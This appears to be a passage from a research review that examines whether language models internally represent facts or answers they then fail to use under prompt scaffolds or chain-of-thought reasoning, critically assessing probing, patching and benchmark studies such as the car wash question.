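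Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built each direction within one dataset by contrasting successful and failed attempts, which avoided confusing differences between datasets with differences in reasoning. The deductive direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deductive questions from 49.0 to 55.2 percent, but raised Gemma-2-9B's by only half a point. On school mathematics, the deductive, inductive and abductive directions each raised Llama's accuracy by about 2 points, so they may represent successful reasoning in general more than any specific form of it.

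### Detecting a scaffold and responding to it

Even a perfect probe for the scaffold would not show how the scaffold affects the answer. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) compared programming prompts with and without a comment telling the model to think step by step. In four small code models, a probe distinguished the two types of prompt with more than 90 percent accuracy by layers 1 to 4.

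The comment's effect on the models' programs varied by model. On a benchmark of 164 problems, it raised the success rate of the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B from 9.8 to 23.2 percent, but lowered the rate of the version trained to follow instructions from 64.6 to 49.4 percent. The loss disappeared in larger instruction-trained Qwen models, where the comment changed the rate by −0.6 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and +2.4 at 14 billion. It made no significant difference to either version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

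The early detection is unsurprising, because every step-by-step prompt contained the same extra line. The probe was trained to detect that line, so it can't show whether a model that failed had represented a correct program. Ghoshal and colleagues attribute about a third of the loss to replies being cut off. The comment made the instruction-trained model's replies 112 tokens longer on average, so more of them hit the 512-token limit before the program was complete. Among replies that fitted within the limit, the success rate still fell from 66.7 to 52.3 percent.

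### When models ignore the scaffold

Models that silently depart from an unsuitable scaffold still appear able to use what they internally represent. Tan and colleagues report separate accuracy figures for replies that used the suitable form of logic as instructed and for replies that used it despite an instruction to use another form. For the six models outside the Olmo family, the replies that went against the instruction were more accurate in 19 of 24 comparisons and never more than about 5 points less accurate. The unsuitable instruction could be read from the open models' activations, but it did little harm to accuracy when the model reasoned in another way.

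Olmo 3 7B is the exception that best fits the hypothesis. Tan and colleagues built a steering direction from the average difference between its compliant and non-compliant replies, matched for instruction and correctness. Adding this direction at layers 14 to 17 raised compliance by up to 29 percent. On αNLI, subtracting it improved accuracy under all three prompts and made the model answer directly more often. The prompts may have kept the model from giving answers it could otherwise reach. But they may also have led to replies without a readable answer, and no probe tested whether the right answer was present in the activations.

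Reasoning models often ignore other kinds of instructions about how to reason. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open reasoning models instructions about the language, length or format of either their chain of thought or their final response. The models followed the instructions in 15.6 percent of chains of thought and 57.3 percent of final responses. No model ever wrote its chain of thought in JSON when told to. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues found that reasoning mode recovered most of the accuracy lost to format requests, since the models probably reasoned in ordinary text and applied the format only at the end.

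## The car wash question and other unstated requirements

Models often reason suitably even when the prompt names an unsuitable form of logic. Some prompts have much more influence, because they determine whether a model considers an unstated fact. The best-known example is the car wash question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? Choosing to drive takes no specialist knowledge. The model only has to notice that the car must be there too, an unstated requirement that overrides the obvious cue of the short distance.

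Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, from February 2026, asked each model the question ten times, with the distance set at 50 metres. Five models said drive every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent said drive. A model can notice that the car has to be at the wash and still answer wrongly, or miss this and answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one reply that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar once chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

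### A template that asks for the goal

Jo tested whether a scaffold helps, using a four-step template from job interview coaching. The model has to describe the Situation, state the Task to be accomplished, choose an Action that accomplishes it, and give the Result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

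| System prompt | Replies that said drive, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and template | 17 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 |
| Role, template, facts and further context | 20 |

Supplying the facts, including that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, helped much less than the template, which contained no information about the car.

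Jo attributes the improvement to the Task step. With the role and template, the Task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones. The model writes this line before it chooses, so the line can affect the choice. Longer replies are a less likely explanation, because the median response time was 7.9 seconds with the template and 7.6 seconds with the role alone. But Jo did not try a plain instruction to think step by step, so the study can't show whether the named steps matter or whether any reasoning before the answer would work as well. Jo could have tested the explanation directly by writing the Task line for the model, once about the car and once about the person.

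After each wrong reply, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without a system prompt, the model then corrected itself 95 percent of the time. The question nearly states the answer, but the corrections show that the model could use the requirement once something drew attention to it. With the role and template, the model corrected two of its three wrong replies. Jo suggests that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon. This is possible, but three replies are too few to show it.

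For Sonnet 4.5, the scaffold did the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Jo did not have access to the model's activations, so it is unclear whether the template brought out information the model already represented or led it to work out something new.

### Answering before reasoning

The template came from InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo put the same four steps back into the system's full production prompt of more than 60 lines. With the original ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat. With the production prompt, it answered "drive" in none of 20 runs using one candidate's profile and in 6 of 20 using another's.

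Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt makes the model answer before it reasons, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when it filled in the JSON answer field first. Jo's main evidence is a reply, from a separate manual test, that opened with "Short answer: Walk." The model then worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and told the user to drive.

In that reply, the model clearly reached its conclusion too early. The reasoning that follows contradicts the first answer, so it looks more like a late correction than the rationalisation Jo describes. The reply also doesn't show that the model had represented the requirement when it wrote "Walk", because it may have worked it out only while writing the steps.

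The 20 failures with the first profile fit this explanation poorly. If the model had answered first and then completed the template, some of those replies should have mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, but none did, according to Jo's text patterns. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned the requirement and six said to drive, but only two did both. The production prompt also gives the model the role of a job candidate and sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps. The line that Jo blames most, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", is literally a request for concrete detail, not an instruction to answer first. Separate tests that move the template, remove the word limit or remove that line would help to distinguish these causes.

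Jo also never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without a system prompt. The newer model may not have needed the template, in which case the long prompt suppressed an answer the model would have given by default. Or the model may have needed the template, and the long prompt stopped the template from working. The first possibility is much closer to the hypothesis. Both studies test one question on one family of models, with 20 runs in most conditions, and neither uses probes. They show that the surrounding instructions can undo a scaffold's benefit, but not whether the model still represents the requirement when that happens.

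### Scenarios with and without the requirement

A model that answers "drive" may be responding to the need to bring the car, or it may favour driving in any question of this kind. To distinguish these, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examine cases where the requirement no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. A model that still answers "drive" was probably not responding to the requirement in the original question.

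They first varied the distance. Seven open-weight models chose between walking and driving, without writing any reasoning, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Some prompts were about a car wash and others about a coffee shop, which a person can reach without a car. The score for each distance $d$ was

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

This is a natural logarithm, so its unit is the *nat*. Adding one nat multiplies the odds of walking over driving by about 2.7. If the requirement fully controlled the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop curve, shifted towards driving:

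$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The average shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 nats. At 100 metres, the shift was too small to overcome the preference for walking in six of the seven models. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away (+0.9 nats), so a shift of −2.5 was enough to change its answer to "drive".

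The model therefore seems to use the requirement, but a stronger cue outweighs it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the shift of −2.0 nats cuts the odds of walking to about a seventh. Some of the shift may come from the word "car" rather than from the requirement, because the two sets of prompts also differ in wording.

The same study introduces the Heuristic Override Benchmark, which has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Each main scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a low price, with an unstated requirement that the tempting option fails, such as that the shop offers the service. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 61.5 percent when something had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash, and between 82 and 93 percent for the other four kinds of requirement.

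To measure whether decisions follow the requirement, the researchers also built 100 stricter pairs. The two versions of a scenario differ by a minimal edit, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Human raters had to agree that the edit reversed the right action. If $C$ is the action that the requirement calls for, a model's *selectivity* is

$$S = P(C \mid \text{requirement applies}) - P(C \mid \text{requirement removed})$$

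A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0, whichever action it favours. The table shows results from July 2026 for six of the ten models tested. The last column covers only car wash-type scenarios in which the requirement applies.

| Model | Chose $C$ when it applied | Chose $C$ when removed | Selectivity | Correct on car wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
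| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on requirements that didn't apply in 18 percent of its answers. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark that only contained scenarios where the requirement applies. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

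### Four conditions for an unused requirement

These results come from outputs alone. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internals of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote several versions of each of 100 scenarios. The unstated requirement applies in the *active* version but not in the *removed* version. The *explicit* version adds a sentence that states the requirement, and a control version adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

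Their title makes two of the three claims set out at the start of the report, that the information is present and that the model doesn't use it. They break these down into four measurable conditions:

- **Knowledge.** A linear probe can tell active prompts from removed ones with more than 80 percent accuracy.
- **Symmetry.** The probe does about equally well on both kinds of prompt, to within 5 points.
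- **Routing.** The probe's signal predicts how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the tempting one. The measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, and the threshold is 0.30.
- **Repair.** Patching in activations from the explicit prompt moves the model towards the right answer by more than 1 nat on active prompts, and changes its preference by at most 1 nat on removed ones.

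The term "conditional activation bottleneck" describes a model that meets every condition except routing. The model represents the requirement and could act on it, but the information does not reliably affect its decision.

| Measurement | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Difference between the two kinds of prompt | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
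| Routing correlation at that layer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Highest routing correlation at any layer | 0.242 | 0.302 |
| Effect of patching on active prompts | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Effect of patching on removed prompts | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the average preference for the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, which is equivalent to raising the odds from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models represent the requirement, and that GPT-OSS-20B is the textbook case of a model that fails to use it in the decision. By their own definition, the textbook case should be Qwen3-14B, because GPT-OSS-20B does not meet the repair condition.

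### Does the probe detect the requirement?

The probe separates two sets of prompts whose wording differs, so it may detect the wording. The scenarios come from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where the active question about the car wash mentions a road trip and the removed one mentions a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of the benchmark's pairs and found that only 4 met their standard for a minimal edit. The two versions differed in length by 10 words on average. The probing study used data from May 2026, two months before the stricter pairs were ready, so its prompts probably had the same weakness.

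Li, Krishnan and Padman kept all versions of a scenario in the same part of the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising scenarios. It could still have relied on a general difference in length or phrasing. The probe reached 80 percent accuracy by layer 3 of Qwen3-14B and 82 percent by layer 2 of GPT-OSS-20B, which is very early for an inference about what a task requires. Accuracy in Qwen3-14B kept rising until layer 27, so later layers may add something more relevant. A probe fitted on the one-word edits would be a much better test.

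The weak routing correlations are also hard to interpret. The right answer is "drive" for active prompts and "walk" for removed ones, and a model that uses the requirement perfectly would strongly prefer the right answer on both. If the probe's score is high on active prompts and low on removed ones, the correlation across all prompts could then be close to zero. The test makes sense only if the calculation ignores the sign of the probe's score or reverses it for removed prompts, and it is unclear from the description whether it does either.

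The models' answers are better evidence of whether they use the requirement. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 76.5 percent of active prompts and 86.8 percent of removed ones. A model that ignored the requirement would choose the same action for both versions of a scenario, so it would get one right and the other wrong, and its two accuracies would add up to about 100 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's add up to 163 percent and Qwen3-14B's to 153 percent, so GPT-OSS-20B, supposedly the textbook case of non-use, changed its answer appropriately more often than Qwen3-14B did.

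### What the patching result means

The position of the patch may explain the contradiction. Li, Krishnan and Padman replaced the activation vector at the last token of the prompt and measured the preference there, before the model had written anything. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it answers. Its average preference at that point was only 0.49 nats on active prompts and 0.05 on removed ones, which suggests that its answer was not yet determined. A patch there could have little effect even if the model later uses the requirement while reasoning. The researchers also note that patching several layers might work even if patching one does not.

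The positive result in Qwen3-14B is more informative, because about a dozen layers of processing remained after the patch at layer 27. But the patch replaced the whole vector, so the effect may not come from the direction the probe found. The new vector also came from a prompt that states the requirement, so the experiment shows that Qwen3-14B can act on a stated requirement, not that it had already inferred the requirement on the prompts it got wrong. The patched set also included all 100 scenarios, not only those the model got wrong, and on average the model already preferred the right answer before the patch.

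A better test of non-use would take only the active prompts that a model gets wrong, and strengthen the probe's direction using activations from active prompts that it gets right. If the model then answered correctly, the result would be harder to explain by anything other than non-use, because nobody would have told the model about the requirement.

### Four prompting strategies

The comparison of prompts in the same study bears on the third claim, that the scaffold is the reason for the gap. Li, Krishnan and Padman added one of four instructions to the start of each question:

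- think step by step
- list the conditions that the goal depends on (precondition listing)
- break the goal into steps or resources (goal decomposition)
- imagine that the most prominent resource or place were unavailable, and check whether the answer would still work (counterfactual check)

Goal decomposition is the closest to Jo's template. The counterfactual check nearly gives the answer away, so the researchers treat it as an upper bound on what a prompt can achieve. The table gives averages over ten models, relative to the same models without the instruction.

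| Strategy | Gain where the requirement applied | Loss where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1.2 points | 47.5 points |
| Precondition listing | 4.3 points | 42.3 points |
| Goal decomposition | 3.4 points | 45.8 points |
| Counterfactual check | 2.0 points | 43.6 points |

Their explanation is that every strategy makes the model mention the requirement, whether or not it applies, and that mentioning it pushes the model towards the more demanding action. The share of replies that mentioned the requirement rose from 30–50 percent to 84–96 percent. These replies were also correct much more often than the others. With step-by-step prompting, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 78.6 percent of replies that mentioned the requirement and 27.0 percent of those that didn't.

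The study adds that at least 91 percent of correct answers came from replies that mentioned the requirement. This sounds like strong support, but most of it follows from how common the mentions were. If $m$ is the share of replies with a mention, and $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies with and without one, the figure is

$$\frac{m\,a}{m\,a + (1-m)\,b}$$

For DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step prompting, $m$ is 0.848 and the result is 94 percent. If mentioning the requirement made no difference to accuracy, $a$ would equal $b$ and the result would still be 85 percent.

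The method of counting mentions can also count replies that never mention the requirement. A reply counts if it shares at least two content words with a standard statement of the requirement. If that statement is "the car must be at the car wash", a reply that recommends walking to the car wash qualifies, because it contains "car" and "wash". The researchers worry about the opposite error, that their method misses paraphrases.

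Even if the explanation is right, it describes the reverse of the hypothesis, because the strategies made models apply a requirement where it didn't belong rather than ignore one they represented. The study also never fitted a probe while a strategy was in use. It tested the strategies on ten models through APIs and fitted its probes on two others, so it didn't measure both probe accuracy and the effect of a strategy on any one model.

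### The losses shrink under different scoring

The large losses may not be real. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the same four strategies on their stricter pairs, using four of the same models. Each model chose option A or B, and a simple program read the choice. The next table compares the accuracy lost on removed prompts in the two studies. A negative number means accuracy improved.

| Model | Step by step, judged by a model | Step by step, read by a program | Goal decomposition, judged by a model | Goal decomposition, read by a program |
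|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.4 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 56.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 59.6 | 0.2 |

Grading could account for much of this difference. In the study with the large losses, a single model, Qwen3-32B, judged all 208,000 replies. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 replies whose choices were already known. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers on removed prompts as wrong when its instructions described the requirement from the active version, but made no mistakes when the instructions left it out. A judge with this error would make models appear to enforce a requirement where it doesn't apply.

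Without a strategy, the models scored between 50 and 87 percent on removed prompts, so Qwen3-32B can't have made this mistake throughout. The grading would have to differ between those runs and the ones with strategies. The two studies also used different scenarios and answer formats, and Li, Zhang and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one factor.

Their own comparison required the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had to answer before it could follow the strategy. Jo blames this order for the failures of the long prompt, and it may hide real effects. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it replies, so it is the fairest comparison. It lost 56.5 points on removed prompts under goal decomposition in one study and gained 0.9 in the other.

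Some effects survived the stricter scoring. Goal decomposition raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 4.1 points, the only one of 12 planned comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The counterfactual check, which the researchers kept out of those 12, lowered the same model's selectivity by 31 points. Nearly all of that drop came from the model applying requirements that were absent, so this kind of overuse does occur with at least one prompt.

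Some results also hint at the effect the hypothesis predicts. Goal decomposition lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 5.4 points on active prompts, where the requirement applied, although the drop in selectivity was not significant after correction. In the larger comparison, Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse on active prompts under all four strategies. On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, precondition listing reduced the share of active prompts Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts from 66.9 to 57.0 percent. The researchers probed two other models, so these two may have represented the requirement without using it, or may not have represented it at all.

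### More thinking and the same bias

Li, Krishnan and Padman also varied how many tokens four reasoning models could spend on thinking, from 256 to 16,384, and found that it made almost no difference. Accuracy was 78 to 89 percent on active prompts and at most 22 percent on removed prompts, down from 60 to 79 percent on removed prompts in the original runs. They conclude that switching on a model's thinking mode makes it apply requirements indiscriminately, and that more thinking does not help.

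The results for DeepSeek-R1 undermine that conclusion. This model always writes a chain of thought, and its interface has no setting for the amount, so the new runs repeated the original ones. Accuracy on removed prompts should therefore have stayed near the original 76 percent, but the reported figures are 17 to 20 percent. Something other than thinking must have changed between the two sets of runs, and a change in the grading would explain the drop. If the grading did change, that could also explain the similar collapse in the other three models and the large losses under the prompting strategies.

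The test also has smaller problems. Claude Opus 4.6 does not accept a thinking budget below 1,024 tokens, so its results for 256 and 1,024 come from the same setting. The study also reports the model's accuracy on removed prompts at 16,384 tokens as −0.02, which is impossible. The test therefore gives no reliable evidence that thinking makes models overuse or neglect unstated requirements.

### How newer models answer

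By July 2026, the strongest models in the stricter test had largely stopped missing unstated requirements like the one in the car wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every such item correctly when the requirement applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 scored only 47 percent. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll that includes GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

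Few published tests cover the models released since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its earlier models at using context to fill routine gaps in instructions, a closely related ability, but a general product description can't replace tests with paired scenarios. A correct answer to the car wash question alone would now prove little, because the question has circulated so widely that a new model may have learned the answer in training. The model would also need to answer "walk" in the gift card scenario.

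## Tasks on which step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy

The cases that best support the hypothesis are those where a model answers correctly straight away but wrongly after reasoning, since they show that the model can produce the right answer. These cases occur mostly on tasks where the model has to infer a pattern from examples. But no study seems to have shown that the right answer was still in the activations when the model wrote the wrong one.

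### Where chain of thought helps

On most tasks, chain of thought either helps or makes little difference. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with chain of thought and 56.1 percent without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On the MMLU exam, up to 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

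Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, preregistered predictions and tested them on three older models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and school science questions. On programming problems, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 23.2 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 28.7. Ghoshal and colleagues found a similar loss in a small code model. Factual recall is a partial exception to the overall pattern, since reasoning can help models retrieve stored facts.

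### Learning a pattern from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that chain of thought lowers accuracy on a family of tasks. Each item shows the model a few inputs with their outputs, all produced by one hidden rule, and asks for the output of a new input. The nine datasets include coloured-grid puzzles written as numbers, translation into invented languages, and operations on lists. The researchers compared direct answering with a plain request to reason first and with two full scaffolds. One scaffold, a ReAct prompt, prescribes a cycle of thought, action and observation. The other, a tree-of-thought prompt, stages a discussion between three imaginary experts.

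The table gives average accuracy, with the figures for all nine datasets calculated from the absolute and relative differences that Zheng and colleagues report for the 16 models they tested.

| Prompt | All nine datasets | MiniARC (small grid puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.1 | 17.1 |
| Chain of thought | 25.0 | 10.4 |
| ReAct | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Tree of thought | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Direct answers did best, and the two scaffolds did worse than free-form reasoning. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the advantage of direct answers grew as that number increased.

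Some of the accuracy lost with the scaffolds probably has nothing to do with reasoning. On MiniARC, Qwen2.5-72B solved 23.5 percent of the puzzles when answering directly but only 0.7 percent (one of 149) with ReAct. A drop this large suggests that most of its ReAct replies had no readable answer. GPT-4o solved 19.6 percent with ReAct, which was better than with plain reasoning (16.1 percent) but worse than with direct answers (22.2 percent).

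All the prompts also required a JSON reply, with any reasoning inside a JSON field. Zheng and colleagues did not test reasoning in ordinary text, so part of the five-point gap between direct answers and chain of thought may come from the JSON requirement. Lee and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy loss, the "format tax", on other tasks.

### A wrong rule and a right answer

One item shows how loosely the stated reasoning and the answer can be connected. The model saw these three examples:

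- [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] becomes [41, 0, 89]
- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22]
- [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73]

The correct rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so the right answer for the new list [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] is [53, 40, 93]. Llama-3.1-405B had to explain its reasoning, write the rule as a short program and then give the answer. Its stated rule was to keep each number that follows a larger one, skipping zeros. That rule fails on the first example, where it would keep the 18. The program returns [89, 21, 53, 40] for the new list, but the model gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93].

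Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of two processes. In *explicit* reasoning, the model states a rule and applies it, while in *implicit* reasoning it goes from the examples to the answer without writing out any steps, as in a direct reply. They argue that the model is poor at finding rules explicitly, and that its mistakes disrupt an implicit guess that would have been better alone. In this item the model still answered with its implicit guess, so it used what it represented despite the reasoning it wrote.

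To see how common this is, the study took the items that models got right after reasoning, and checked whether the same model could state the rule and whether it answered correctly without reasoning. In the list tasks, items with a wrong rule and a right direct answer were 7.5 times as common as items with a right rule and a wrong direct answer. In one of the invented languages, they were 3.6 times as common. This comparison favours the implicit process, because a rule has to work in general while a direct answer has to be right only once. The rules also came from a separate prompt, so they may differ from whatever the model relied on in the original reply. "Implicit reasoning" here means only that a direct reply was correct, since the study did not examine the activations.

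### Override, dilution or replacement

At least three things could make a model lose an answer that it gives directly:

- *Override*: the model still represents the right answer when it finishes reasoning, but follows its written text instead.
- *Dilution*: the reasoning puts hundreds of tokens between the examples and the answer, which weakens the signal from the examples whatever the text contains.
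- *Replacement*: direct answers come from a different process, which doesn't run, or doesn't finish, when the model has been asked to reason.

The hypothesis describes only override. Dilution and replacement are forms of loss, in which the model no longer has a usable answer or never forms one.

Zheng and colleagues tested for dilution by having six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models either recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down from a number between 50 and 400, which filled roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew, so dilution does occur. But on MiniARC and one of the language tasks, models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer. The content of the reasoning must therefore also do harm, through either override or replacement. The test can't distinguish between those two,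 because the models still have to answer directly after the filler.

In another test, the researchers moved each model's reasoning to the front of the prompt, before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain of thought, but lower than with direct answers given without any reasoning. They took this as further evidence for dilution, since the examples were again next to the answer. However, they had also used GPT-4o mini to delete any final answer from the reasoning. If a model tends to copy the conclusion it has just written, deleting a wrong conclusion would raise accuracy wherever the reasoning was placed. Moving the reasoning without deleting its conclusion would have shown how much of the gain came from position.

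Models trained to reason recovered some of the loss. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent on three of the datasets. DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model, averaged 26.5 percent when it answered directly. On MiniARC, R1 scored 28.9 percent, while V3 scored 27.5 percent directly and 15.4 percent with prompted reasoning. Two smaller reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged only 18.7 and 13.5 percent. R1's chains were much longer than V3's, so if dilution were the main problem, R1 should have done worse than V3 with prompted reasoning. It seems more likely that R1 checks its rules against the examples and writes fewer bad ones.

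### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

In an earlier study, *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology to look for such losses. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and predicted that chain of thought would hurt models on the three where they expected models to share the human limitation.

One of the three was an artificial grammar task. People see strings of letters generated by hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They generally do this well by intuition and less well when they have to explain themselves. GPT-4o classified 94.0 percent of strings correctly when it answered directly and 62.5 percent after a chain of thought. A tree-of-thought procedure raised its accuracy only to 64.6 percent. The reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3 points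 below GPT-4o.

In the second task, models had to recognise a face among several photographs. All six models did worse with chain of thought, though the drop was not significant for one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8 to 94.8 percent. The human parallel is *verbal overshadowing*, in which people who describe a face become worse at recognising it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a registered replication found an effect near the original size with the original timing, but only a fraction of that size when people wrote the description immediately after watching a video of the face.

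The third task provides more evidence about how reasoning lowers accuracy. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after every guess. One feature matched the label for 80 percent of the vehicles, while each vehicle had a unique colour that identified it. The table shows the average number of passes before a model got the whole list right, up to a limit of 15.

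| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

After the first pass, the context contained the right label for every vehicle, so a model only had to look it up. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 80 percent, which is what it would get by applying the 80 percent rule and ignoring the exceptions. If dilution were the cause, the errors would be spread more or less randomly across the vehicles. Accuracy that levels off at the rule's success rate suggests instead that the model wrote down the rule and followed it. This is the clearest behavioural evidence that written reasoning can keep a model from using information it has been given, but it can't show whether the model still represented the right label when it answered (override) or never looked it up (replacement).

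Liu, Geng and colleagues expected no such loss on the other three tasks, and the results were mixed. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of sentences. It made no significant difference to judgements about tilting cups of water, and it usually helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features.

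The grammar task would be a good test for override inside a model, because the answer is yes or no and reasoning causes a large drop in accuracy. Researchers could fit one probe to the activations just before the answer in runs with reasoning, and another at the same point in runs with filler of equal length. Under override, the probe should still do well after reasoning, even though the model's answers are less accurate. Under dilution, both probes should do badly. Under replacement, the probe should do badly after reasoning and well after filler. The experiment would need an open model that shows the same drop in accuracy as GPT-4o.

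### Do newer models show the same losses?

No published study seems to have rerun these exact tasks on the leading models of 2026. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest to replicating the grammar result. In that study, GPT-4o was generally more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini on two artificial grammars, but the statistical evidence was moderate and the two models differ in other ways besides whether they reason.

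*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer hidden rules from records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. On one unusual chess rule, models without a reasoning mode, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were right 55 to 65 percent of the time, while reasoning models were right less than 25 percent of the time. But the reasoning models may simply have been weaker, since two of the four had only 32 billion parameters and a third was a "mini" version. Every model also had to put the rule into words, so the study did not compare stating a rule with guessing without stating one.

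Tests that switch reasoning on and off in a single model are better evidence. *SyntaxBench* (2026) is a set of tasks on the letters in a string. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without thinking. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intent, but hurt on some trick questions where their initial answer had been right.

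*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that hybrid models often keep reasoning when thinking is turned off. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. Comparing the two modes may therefore understate how much reasoning helps or hurts.

Models also write more on harder questions, so longer reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers even when it doesn't cause them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) partly addresses this problem by capping the number of thinking tokens. On questions about what other people believe, long deliberation was associated with wrong answers, and the cap reduced the failures. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that chain of thought had little effect on visual perception or made it worse, which agrees with the face results. Newer models still lose accuracy, but the losses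 look smaller and less consistent than the 31 points GPT-4o lost on the grammar task.

### Patching from failed reasoning

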